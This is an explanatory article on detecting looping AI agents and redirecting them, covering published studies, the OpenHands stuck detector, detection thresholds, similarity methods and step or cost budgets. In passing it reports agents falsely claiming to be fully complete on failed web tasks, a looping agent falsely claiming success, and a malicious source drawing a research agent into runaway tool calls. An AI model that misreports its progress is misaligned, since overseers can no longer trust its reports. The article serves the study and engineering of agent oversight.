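# How to detect a looping AI agent at run time and get it to change course

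## What an agent loop is and why agents stay in one

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Agents fix software, operate websites and answer questions from company records, often over dozens or hundreds of actions. One common failure is a loop, in which the agent keeps repeating something that achieves nothing until something outside the model stops it.

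*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. The agent ran on Jev, a fast decision model that scores the permitted actions and takes the highest-scoring one, and it had put the tomato in without cooling it. It opened the microwave and saw a tomato, closed the microwave, examined it while it was closed, and was about to examine it again. Without intervention, the agent continued until it reached its limit of 100 actions. When the researchers let a larger language model take over for only two actions, to open the microwave and take the tomato out, Jev finished the task by itself at step 34.

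A *step* is one action together with the observation it returns, and the *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the actions, records the trajectory and can intervene, as it did when it intercepted the repeated "examine". Before each choice, it also assembles the *context*, the text and images that the model receives. The model has no other memory of the run, so the agent can't use anything that has dropped out of the context.

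The loops discussed here come from the model's choices. Programmers also use "agent loop" for the normal alternation of model call and action, which *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes as the backbone of every coding agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) deals with a different problem, in which program code keeps calling the model because no limit on turns, retries or time covers that code path.

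### Repetition without progress

A loop is a stretch of a trajectory in which the agent repeats an action, or a cycle of actions, without progress. Yu and colleagues count repeated pairs of state and action, because the same action can be useful once the state has changed. For example, opening the microwave again makes sense if the tomato has been in the fridge in the meantime. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to tool calls, counting a call as looping if the agent has made it before with the same arguments and gets back the same observation. About 30% of the repeated calls by its Qwen3-8B agent returned something new, so a rule based only on the calls would have wrongly flagged them as loops.

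An agent that repeats a call and gets an identical result may still not be stuck in a loop. An agent waiting for a long computation may check its status five times, get "still running" each time, and be right to check again. Retrying once after a network timeout is also sensible. *EmailBench* (2026) warns that repeated calls to one tool may be an agent paging through results or fetching several records. Some failures also need no intervention from a monitor. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a coding task where a testing package was missing. Without help, the agent installed it. When a monitor responded to the error with a prompt to reconsider, the agent first tried to write code around the problem and installed the package only after more failures.

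Slow search is not a loop either. An agent on its fortieth file may be wasting money, but each file tells it something.

Progress is harder to observe than repetition. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) tracked progress step by step for GPT-5.5 on web tasks and found that the first two actions brought the largest reported gains, 23.6 and 19.0 percentage points. Later actions went disproportionately into checking, recovery and renewed exploration. The audit recommends treating a plateau after a fast start as a cue to verify the result or change strategy. It also shows that the agent's own account of its progress is not enough evidence by itself. In seven failed runs the agent claimed to be 100% complete, and none of the 40 analysable runs that ran out of actions had verifiably finished.

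Language models can also repeat words within a single output, with no action or observation in between. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked a Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations and got "Volans" for each of the last 41 entries. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, study the same failure in written-out reasoning, where sampling more randomly reduces it. A harness that compares steps would not detect either case, because the repetition happens within one step.

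### The forms a loop takes

The simplest form is exact repetition. Chen and colleagues show an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got the coordinates 3,0. It never marked that server as visited, so it later ran the same search twice more and got the same answer. In alternation, the agent switches between two actions. *CANDID* (2026), which describes a loop detector for agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives the example of clicking back and forth between two nearby points. Longer cycles go through three or more actions before repeating, as in the microwave example. A detector that compares each action only with the one before it will miss both alternation and longer cycles.

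Loops are hardest to spot when the agent rewords its attempts, changing the search terms, the arguments or the script but keeping the same approach. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. In a harness that condensed the agent's history after every step, the agent had recorded its answer by the ninth call but spent about 300 more actions "verifying" it.

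Some evidence suggests that approximate repetition is also more persistent than exact repetition. Yang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30 bug-fixing tasks without assistance. On three occasions the agent made the same call twice in a row, and each time it then did something else. They also detected 36 stretches of trajectory that only resembled earlier ones, and after 32 of these, another came later in the same run. Three cases are few, but they suggest that exact duplicates, which are the easiest loops to detect, may often be the loops that least need detecting.

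### Why the agent does not leave

A failed action usually leaves the environment unchanged. The drawer is still locked, and the page still shows the same orders. If the context were unchanged too, a model that always takes its most probable action would choose the same action again. In practice, the harness adds the failed action and its error message to the context, which should help the model choose a different one.

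*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this expectation on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At a fixed point in a task, Gumaan measured the probability the models assigned to a call that would fail there, before and after the failure entered the context. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failing one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure, 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying text from their context, and any understanding of the error was too weak to outweigh this. The effect was milder in larger models within a family, and the experiment doesn't show whether it persists in models many times the size.

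Chen and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-8B repeated a call less often when the call was on record. At 300 points in its runs, they asked the model for its next action twice, once with its latest completed call on record and once with that record deleted. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This conflicts with Gumaan's result less than it seems to, because Gumaan used calls the models would seldom have made, so the record mainly gave them something to copy. Chen and colleagues used calls the model had just chosen, so deleting the record put it back in the situation that had produced them. In Gumaan's own free-running trials, deleting the failed attempt also made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent.

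An agent needs a record of its earlier steps to avoid looping, but having one doesn't always prevent loops. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history. When the harness summarised older steps to save space, 57.3% of runs looped, and a quarter of all the summarised runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word.

An agent's choices may start to narrow well before it first repeats itself. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured how widely a model spread its probability over possible outputs, and found that its choices became more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before a loop began. Recovery is not always rare, although they describe it that way. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where agents navigate between Wikipedia pages by following links, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and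 recovered in 62% of those. How often an agent enters a loop is also separate from how readily it gets out. On the medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of cases and Llama in 17%.

A simple calculation shows how much the second one matters. Suppose that after each repeat the agent repeats once more with probability p and otherwise does something else. The chance of exactly k further repeats is pᵏ(1 − p), and the expected number is p/(1 − p). At p = 0.6, the expected number is 1.5, and the loop is over before anyone needs to act. At p = 0.98, it is 49, and about two thirds of such loops would last at least another 20 steps. The expected number rises steeply as p approaches 1, so lowering p from 0.98 to 0.96 cuts it from 49 to 24. Even an intervention with a slight effect on each choice can therefore save many steps.

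Treating p as constant is a simplification. It fits a model that draws each answer independently from the same distribution, which *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) assumes to prove that concentrated distributions make duplicates predictable. Real agents read their own history, so p can change. Pipis and colleagues found that within one output, a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows with each repeat, and a similar effect between steps would raise p. A new error message or a changed page can lower it. Loops also differ in p. If half of them had p = 0.6 and half had p = 0.98, more than 99% of those still running after ten further repeats would have p = 0.98. If a harness waited briefly before intervening, most of the p = 0.6 loops would therefore end on their own, and a loop that was still running would probably have p = 0.98.

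### Do loops cause failure?

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) gave a robot a mechanical puzzle, a panel with four movable joints, some of which block others in a pattern that the agent has to infer. OpenAI's o1 chose which joint to move at each step and had up to 20 steps. It solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it saw ordinary camera images or an exact description of the joints, but it took 15 steps to reach that rate with the more precise information, compared with 11 with the images.

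To find out why, Zenkri and Brock ran 210 trials in a simulation with GPT-4o, misreporting the outcomes of actions with a set probability from 0% to 60%. The agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all reports were true. Success peaked at about 2.85 times that rate when 40% of reports were false. Loops appeared in roughly 80% of trials with no false reports, were about 26% less frequent at the 40% setting, and became more frequent again beyond it. The share of trials with a loop correlated with the success rate at r = −0.69. They suggest that a failed move leaves the agent looking at the same state repeatedly, and that a false report gives it something new to react to.

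This does not prove that loops caused the failures, because the experiment varied the noise and only observed the loops. The noise may have helped in some other way. The measure is also biased. Zenkri and Brock count any sequence of three or more actions that recurs within a trial as a loop. Successful trials end early and leave less room for recurrence, so failed trials can contain more loops simply because they run longer. With four joints there are only 64 possible sequences of three, so even an agent choosing at random would often repeat one. Zenkri and Brock call loops a "candidate mechanism" and note that the models are no longer current.

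A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success rises. Chen and colleagues used a blocker that refused exact duplicates, which lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 46.7% but left success at about 25%. Training the model on its own loops cut the rate to 6.1%, and success still barely changed. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some loops therefore cause failure, but many occur in runs that would have failed anyway.

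### How common loops are

Published rates of looping depend heavily on how a loop is defined. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call three turns in a row, while Chen and colleagues count a single repeat.

| Source | Agent and setting | What counts as a loop | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | two unnamed models | same call three or more turns running | 12.4% and 28.9% |
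| Duan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B; Klear-8B-SFT | same or equivalent actions without progress | 13.7%; 26.7% |
| Sourati and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, data questions | an identical action twice | 28–29% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, full history; summarised history | same call, same observation | 34.0%; 47.1% |

Stronger models loop less. *TIDE* (2026) found this within model families, and in tests by Sourati and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra repeated themselves less than the two models in the table. But condensing the history added repeated actions in every group of models, including the stronger ones. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5. On one set of business questions, 42% of its runs reached 100 or more model calls, compared with none when the history was left intact.

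### Three jobs and four measures

An intervention on a running agent can detect the loop, redirect the agent, or end the run. A tool that does one of these well may not help with the others. For instance, the rule in *CANDID* flags plausible repetition, and a model then checks whether the agent is stuck.

Judging an intervention takes four measures, and in practice one can improve without the others. The *loop rate* is the share of runs that contain a loop. *Change in the next action* is whether the agent does something different after the intervention. *Task success* is whether it completes the job, and *resource use* covers steps, tokens, time and money.

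Yang and colleagues sent reminders and advice to coding agents. Depending on the setting, the agents substantively changed their behaviour after 61.6% to 90.9% of the justified interventions against longer detours, but they fixed about as many bugs as they did unaided. A different action doesn't show that the agent has understood its situation, since the change may be a coincidence. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) therefore gives an agent full marks only if its reasoning also acknowledges the repetition.

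A falling loop rate can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-8B at points where the untrained model had looped, it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Some of its loops had therefore ended because the agent stopped working on the task. Stopping is useful if the run would have failed anyway, and it partly explains why steps per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67 while the success rate stayed level. Cost can also fall without reducing success. On ALFWorld, GPT-6 Astra completed every task when it made all the decisions, at 46 cents a task. Yu and colleagues got the same score for about 5 cents a task by letting Jev act and using GPT-6 Astra only when Jev began to repeat itself.

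## Rules that spot repeated actions: the OpenHands stuck detector

The way to notice a loop with the least compute is to compare the agent's recent steps with one another in ordinary code. A *detector* is a fixed rule in the harness that flags a suspected loop without calling a model. It uses almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same record, but it matches only the patterns its programmers wrote down. OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and repairs software, has a detector that is on by default. The detector's rules are public, so anyone can work through them by hand.

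### The five patterns

The OpenHands detector checks the recent history since the user's last message. The simplest pattern it looks for is the same action returning the same observation four times in a row. If the action produces an error each time, three times is enough. The lower number makes sense because an error is already some evidence that the action isn't working.

The detector also flags an agent that sends three messages in a row with no user input and no progress. An older version of OpenHands required the three messages to be identical, with no observation between them.

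For alternation between two steps, the documentation gives a threshold of "6+ cycles", which would mean at least twelve steps. The older code checked only the last six steps, or three cycles. The "6" may therefore still refer to steps, and anyone relying on this rule should test whether it counts steps or cycles.

The last pattern is repeated summarising. When the history exceeds the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in, an error occurs and the harness replaces part of the history with a summary. If the summary is still too long, the error recurs and the harness summarises again, without the agent doing any work in between. The older code flagged this only if the history contained at least ten summaries. OpenHands lets developers change the thresholds for the other four patterns but lists no setting for this one.

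When the detector checks whether two events are the same, it ignores timestamps, event IDs and usage metrics, which differ even when an agent repeats itself exactly. In *Fix/update controller is_stuck()*, an early code review of the detector on GitHub, the developers agreed that only the content of an observation should matter. The current detector compares the content and tool name of observations. For actions, it also compares the *thought*, the short explanation that the agent writes alongside the action.

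Including the thought in the comparison is a serious weakness because language models often reword their explanations. An agent could list the same folder ten times, and the actions would not match if it worded the thought differently each time, such as "let me check the folder" and then "I'll look at the folder again".

When a pattern matches, OpenHands halts the run and marks it as stuck, a final state like finished or failed. Developers can write a different response, but by default the agent gets no advice or chance to try again. If the user sends a new message, the count restarts from zero, so the agent could repeat the same loop for another four steps.

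### A trace worked by hand

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that misreads dates, and suppose its thought stays the same whenever it repeats an action.

| Step | Action | Observation | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the tests | date test fails | nothing |
| 2 | search for "parse_date" | no matches | nothing |
| 3 | search for "parseDate" | no matches | nothing |
| 4 | search for "date_parser" | no matches | nothing |
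| 5 | search for "read_date" | no matches | nothing |
| 6 | search for "get_date" | no matches | nothing |
| 7 | open dates.py | error: no such file | 1 error of 3 |
| 8 | open dates.py | error: no such file | 2 errors of 3 |
| 9 | list the source folder | lib, main.py | 1 step of 4 |
| 10 | list the source folder | lib, main.py | 2 steps of 4 |
| 11 | list the source folder | lib, main.py | 3 steps of 4 |
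| 12 | list the source folder | lib, main.py | 4 of 4, run halted |

The detector catches the loop at steps 9 to 12. The first folder listing was sensible, so the loop wasted three steps. At steps 7 and 8, the agent tried a missing file twice and then moved on without help. The detector has a threshold of three, so it correctly did not flag those two attempts.

The detector misses the searches at steps 2 to 6 because each one uses a new term, so no two actions match and the count never gets past one. The agent is guessing names without looking at the code, and it could go on until it ran out of budget.

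The rules also miss any cycle of three or more different actions, such as the microwave loop in ALFWorld, because they check only for a single repeated step or two that alternate. The state-action count that Yu and colleagues use catches these cycles because it ignores whatever happened between repeats. Their harness intercepts the third attempt before it runs. The count requires a short description of the state, which is easy in a text game, where location and inventory cover most of it, but harder in a software project, where almost any file could be part of the state. VLAA-GUI, an agent that operates a graphical interface, counts recurring screens instead.

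Some loops are spread out even further. *CURA* (2026), which tests alarms for agents that operate a computer, includes a manual review of six failed runs that had reached their step limit. Four were loops, and in three of those the agent reopened the same spreadsheet wizard roughly every 15 steps while switching between menus, macros and scripts. A broader rule flagged a run if the same three-action sequence recurred at least three times over more than 40 steps and at most 8 of the last 20 actions were new. It agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. But it also flagged agents that were correctly formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches.

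### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of n lets every loop run for n steps before the detector acts. A lower threshold saves steps but causes more false alarms.

Suppose an agent doing legitimate work has probability q of repeating its previous step and getting the same result. A false alarm at threshold n needs n − 1 such repeats in a row, so the chance that any one action starts a false alarm is about qⁿ⁻¹. If q = 0.1, this is 0.01 for n = 3 and 0.0001 for n = 5. Over runs of 100 actions, that would mean about one false alarm per run at n = 3 and about one per 100 runs at n = 5. With the higher threshold, the detector catches each real loop only two steps later.

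Whether that tradeoff is good depends on what the detector does next. If it halts the run, a false alarm can throw away an hour of useful work, which is much worse than letting a looping agent run for two extra steps. If it only sends the agent a reminder, n = 3 may be fine.

Waiting also gives short loops time to end on their own. With a repeat probability of 0.6, only 36% of loops would go from three identical steps to five, compared with 96% at 0.98.

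The formula assumes that repeats are independent, but in practice they cluster. An agent waiting for a build to finish might repeat its status check with probability 0.95, for which the formula gives 0.90 at n = 3 and 0.81 at n = 5. Raising the threshold barely helps here, so the detector needs a better definition of a repeat.

### Polling, tests and long files

An agent that polls a job, repeatedly checking whether it has finished, matches the OpenHands rule after four "still running" replies. The older code was worse because it compared shell results only by the command and its exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded. It would have treated a status check that returned "40% complete" and then "60% complete" as giving the same result twice.

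OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents on many companies' models, lets the developer exempt a status-checking tool from detection. But the agent can then keep checking a job that has crashed, and only a budget will stop it. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* has a separate rule for known polling tools, which detects when the state hasn't changed.

The OpenHands rules usually don't flag an agent for rerunning tests after an edit, because each new edit breaks up the repetition. OpenRouter, however, counts repeats separately for each tool, and using other tools in between doesn't reset the count. If an agent has a dedicated tool for running tests, OpenRouter could therefore block its tests once the count reaches three, however much code the agent has changed between runs.

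A better sign of progress is whether the failures change. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of coding agents, uses a rule to flag a possible loop and then a model to confirm it, as *CANDID* does. The model sees the agent's last 24 actions and is prompted to treat changing failures as progress and to look for repeated kinds of edits, tests or failures. A fixed rule could do part of this by comparing the lists of failing tests, but an agent may need several edits before the first test passes.

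A detector can easily tell paging through a long file from a loop if the agent asks for lines 1 to 200 and then for lines 201 to 400, since both the arguments and the results change. If the tool has a "next page" command instead, the calls are identical and only the results differ. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, a component for Python agents, has a rule that checks only the tool and its arguments, so it would trigger on the third page. OpenHands also compares the results, so it would let the agent keep reading.

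Vstorm compares *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from the arguments or results. This is faster than comparing long texts but just as strict, because changing one character changes the hash. It would therefore miss a loop in which the agent adds a new timestamp to every call. OpenRouter lets developers choose which arguments to compare for each tool, so the detector can ignore the timestamp.

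Vstorm also has a rule that detects when a tool keeps returning the same result. It stores a hash of the result with the tool's name but not the arguments, so it should catch the failed searches in the trace above by step 4. But it would also flag an agent that searched three folders for a leaked password and correctly found nothing. Any rule loose enough to catch reworded attempts will also flag some work that is repetitive for good reason.

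### Warning before blocking

A detector that is sometimes wrong can start with a mild response. By default, Vstorm's detector tells the agent after three repeats that it is repeating itself and should try something else. OpenRouter's detector is off by default. With the recommended settings, it records the loop at a count of two, refuses the repeated call at three and ends the run at six. Developers can also add a reminder to the agent or a turn on a stronger model. Reflexion, an earlier method, has the agent write a self-critique when it repeats itself.

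OpenClaw allows many more repeats. It warns after 10, and blocks after 20 only if the results have been identical too. Its documentation recommends this detector for smaller models and describes it as rarely necessary for the strongest ones. By default, only a narrower check is on. It examines the first three calls after the harness has shortened an overlong history, and ends the run if all three have the same tool, arguments and result. Checking at that point is sensible because agents with summarised histories loop more often.

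The companies publish no measurements to support these defaults, and blocking at three repeats and blocking at 20 can't both be right for the same agent. OpenRouter explains that blocking alone is risky because the model can keep requesting the blocked call forever. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this danger is real. With their duplicate blocker, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker.

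### Comparing meaning

A detector can also look for text that is similar but not identical. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* defines stalled reasoning by the fraction of distinct words across two consecutive pieces of reasoning that appear in both, with a threshold of 75%. One of the two models in that evaluation repeated its actions but seldom its reasoning, while the other kept restating the same plan after that plan had failed.

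However, word overlap doesn't capture meaning. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, which scores runs after they finish, uses a stricter threshold of 85% and also compares the order of the text. According to its documentation, it would miss the similarity between "Search for Paris weather" and "Look up the forecast in Paris".

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested a method that relies more on meaning. They built a stock-market assistant and gave it 525 questions under each of three sets of instructions, producing 1,575 trajectories. They labelled 57 of these as bad cycles, either because the run had hit a recursion limit or because a manual check showed the agent regenerating information it already had.

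One of their methods counts how often one component calls another. A second looks for sequences of calls that recur unusually often within a trajectory. A third uses an *embedding* model, which turns each output into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This third method flags pairs of related outputs whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the two lists point in the same direction, is above 0.85. The combined method applies this comparison only where the sequence check has found a possible cycle.

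*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really contained a bad cycle. *Recall* is the share of bad cycles that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of calls between components | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Recurring sequences of calls | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Sequences and similarity combined | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Similarity alone found 52 of the 57 bad cycles but also flagged 267 healthy runs. Most of the errors came from share prices, because the embedding model gave very similar results for two companies' price histories even when the numbers differed substantially. A useful comparison therefore looked like a repeat.

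The combined method's figures work out to about 49 cycles found and 30 false alarms. The false alarms affected only 2% of healthy runs, and precision is low mainly because bad cycles were rare. If 30% of runs had contained one and the error rates had stayed the same, precision would have been about 95%. The rarity of bad cycles also makes the method's 98% accuracy less impressive, since a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 96%.

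The results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new trajectories, because George and colleagues report the thresholds that worked best on these ones. They also analysed finished runs and left real-time detection to future work.

### Effect on task success

By default, the OpenHands detector halts the run, which can't complete the task. It can raise the success rate only indirectly, for instance if the money it saves pays for a second attempt, and it lowers the rate whenever it stops an agent that would have recovered. Chen and colleagues found that, on average across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without a loop, so about two in five looping runs still succeeded. They count a single repeat as a loop, so a detector with a threshold of two would have halted many of these runs, and the OpenHands detector would have halted fewer.

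Stopping loops early could save actions and tokens. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B with summarised histories, looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average than runs without a loop and used about 11,000 more tokens. Some of that difference may be because the looping runs involved harder tasks.

I found no published comparison of OpenHands with the detector on and off. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the old and new versions of the whole system, so its results can't show how much the detector contributes. With Claude Sonnet 4, both versions solved 68.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

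Repetition rules have raised success rates in other studies when the harness did more than halt the run. In one control experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced each repeated action with the next-best choice of the decision model Jev, without calling a larger model. Success rose from 77.6% to 88.8% on ALFWorld, from 39% to 62% on a navigation task and from 54% to 66% on a cooking game. Chen and colleagues' blocker also acted on exact repeats, but success barely changed. One likely reason is that Jev chooses from a ranked list of permitted actions, so it always had a reasonable alternative, while Qwen3-8B had to generate a new call itself.

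## Step and cost limits, and what a forced stop leaves behind

A *budget* is a cap on steps, tokens, time or money that applies whether or not the agent is looping. The harness needs only a running total to enforce it. A budget of 50 steps would have stopped the agent that kept guessing function names in the OpenHands trace. But a budget can also stop slow, useful work, and a loop that begins at step 10 can still run for another 40 steps.

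Budgets also catch runs in which every step is new. SC Media, a security news site, reported a simulation in which a malicious source kept giving a research agent more "related topics" to investigate. Without limits, the agent kept making tool calls until the simulation ended at 500. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off for runaway searches, the agent made only one call. The simulation tested the three safeguards together, so it doesn't show that the budget alone would have been enough.

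Each kind of cap limits a different kind of waste. A step cap won't stop a command that hangs for an hour, and a time cap won't stop an agent that spends heavily within a few minutes. One harness in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) capped the agent at 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes, and any single command at two minutes. Some caps are rarely reached. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding contest between language models, allowed 30 steps and $1 per round. The models almost never reached the cost limit, but some often ran out of steps.

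### Why long loops are expensive

The harness sends the history to the model again at every step. If each step adds d tokens, the model reads d tokens at step 1, 2d at step 2 and nd at step n. The total over n steps is

d(1 + 2 + … + n) = d × n(n + 1)/2.

At 2,000 new tokens a step, a 100-step run processes 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million input tokens but produces only 200,000 tokens of new text. A 200-step run processes 40.2 million, about four times as many. A loop late in a run also costs more than the same loop early on. In the 100-step run, the first 20 steps process 420,000 tokens and the last 20 process 3.62 million.

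Caching lowers the cost considerably. Providers can store the processed form of a text and charge less for that text, often about a tenth of the normal price, when the next request begins with it. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) simulated caching for 600 published coding trajectories. With near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and pricing every token in full overestimated the cost about sevenfold. At $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, the input for the 100-step example falls from $30.30 to $3.57. Long loops are still disproportionately expensive, since doubling the run to 200 steps more than triples the cost, to $13.14.

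A harness that responds to a loop by passing the full history to a different model loses this discount, because the new model has to process that history from the beginning. Kumar calculates that running a single step on a cheaper model saves money only if that model's normal input price is below the first model's cached price.

Kumar found that the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between trajectories (on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of a tool result explained 4%. Cutting steps is therefore a more promising way to save money than shortening tool results, but Kumar did not test whether agents can take fewer steps and still finish their tasks.

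### Choosing the limit

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They first ran a coding agent with three models and no step limit. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the steps each model had taken. Claude 4 Sonnet's 75th-percentile limit was about 64 steps, because three quarters of its unlimited runs had finished by then. After every step, the harness showed the agent how many steps it had left.

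The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost of all 100 tasks.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |

Gao and Peng recommend setting the limit at the 75th percentile, which cut costs by 24% to 68%. With that limit, Gemini solved two more tasks out of 100 than it did without one, and Claude solved four fewer, but both differences could easily be chance. The tightest limit clearly hurt results, especially for Gemini, which had only 19 steps and produced no patch for 63 tasks.

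The limit at the 75th percentile removed 28% of Gemini's steps but 65% of its input tokens, because it cut off the ends of the longest runs, where each step resends the most history.

The dollar figures are calculated with every input token at full price. If 98.6% of Claude's input had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the unlimited runs would have cost about $90 instead of $585. The 75th-percentile limit would still have saved about 21%, compared with 24% without caching, so caching lowers the bill much more than it lowers the percentage saved.

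One bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows how a limit might help with loops. Without a limit, Gemini misdiagnosed the bug and spent 82 steps rewriting, undoing and retrying its own changes, then submitted a wrong fix. With the limit and the reminders, it found the cause and fixed the bug in 35 steps. Gao and Peng credit deadline pressure. But agents vary between attempts, and the run with the limit may have started with a better diagnosis by chance.

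Gao and Peng also tried giving the agent the 50th-percentile limit and extending it once, to the 75th, if the agent ran out. This cost 12% to 24% less than allowing the higher limit from the start, and the three models solved 70%, 64% and 59% of tasks, almost the same as before. The saving suggests that agents pace themselves by the limit they are given. Gao and Peng attribute the saving to a fixed limit wasting steps on easy tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that ignored its limit would finish an easy task at the same step either way.

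A single limit doesn't suit every project. In *TokenEconomizer*'s profiling, failed runs on Matplotlib, a plotting library, averaged 45 steps and successful ones 20. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31. A step limit could separate many failures from successes on Matplotlib, but on Sphinx it would stop many runs that were about to succeed.

The system therefore sets each project's step budget at 1.25 times the 90th percentile of steps in its past successful runs. If nine out of ten successful runs finished within 40 steps, the budget would be 50. Counting only successes prevents long loops in failed runs from raising the limit. When a run exceeds the budget, the harness asks a model whether the agent is stuck. If the model is confident that it is, the agent first receives advice. The harness ends the run if the failures recur and the model again finds the agent stuck.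 It can override the model's verdict only at 2.5 times the budget, and only if the agent also shows heavy editing, many errors and repeated failures.

This part of *TokenEconomizer*, a guard that also responds to repeated errors, reduced costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8 when used alone. The success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. The guard saves much less than a fixed limit, but it is also much less likely to stop an agent that is making progress. Raising a limit is not always safer, because a looping agent given more steps can end up falsely claiming success.

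### Telling the agent its remaining budget

To estimate what the reminders contributed, Gao and Peng went back to the unlimited runs and counted a task as solved only if the agent had finished within the limit. This simulates a limit that the agent doesn't know about. With the limit set at the 25th percentile, Claude solved 24% of tasks in the simulation and 60% with reminders. At the 75th percentile, it solved 63% and 71%.

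The reminders seem to have made the agent finish earlier. But the comparison counts every run that reached the silent cap as a failure, even if the agent had already fixed the bug and was only checking its work. A harness that submitted the existing edits would have narrowed the gap.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a better control. In the main test, an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repaired short programs with a budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two typical attempts. The model received no message about the budget in the first condition, a sentence stating the budget in the second, and a placebo sentence of similar length in the third, which mentioned only that the task was part of a batch of evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs.

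| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No cap, no message | 73.5% |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |

Stating the budget appeared to improve results by 4.4 percentage points, but the irrelevant placebo sentence improved them by 7.2. The difference was −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), so the comparison gives no evidence that budget awareness caused the improvement. Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown after every attempt and several other wordings, and found no sizeable benefit from any of them.

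The cap lowered success by 20 points but cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. A quarter of the uncapped runs ran until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs probably account for most of the difference.

The two studies may disagree because their agents had different amounts to plan. An agent with two attempts at a short program can do little with a warning except try to write it correctly, while an agent with 44 steps can respond by exploring less and leaving time for the fix. The 36-point gap for Claude is also much larger than the 7-point placebo effect, though the models and tasks differed. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* added a running count of commands to its harness because agents without one tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing, which supports this explanation.

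Budget information can also make an agent do more. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied web-search agents that gave up too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question, but it averaged about 14 searches and 1.4 pages. When the harness reported the used and remaining budget after each tool call, accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, rose from 12.6% to 14.6%.

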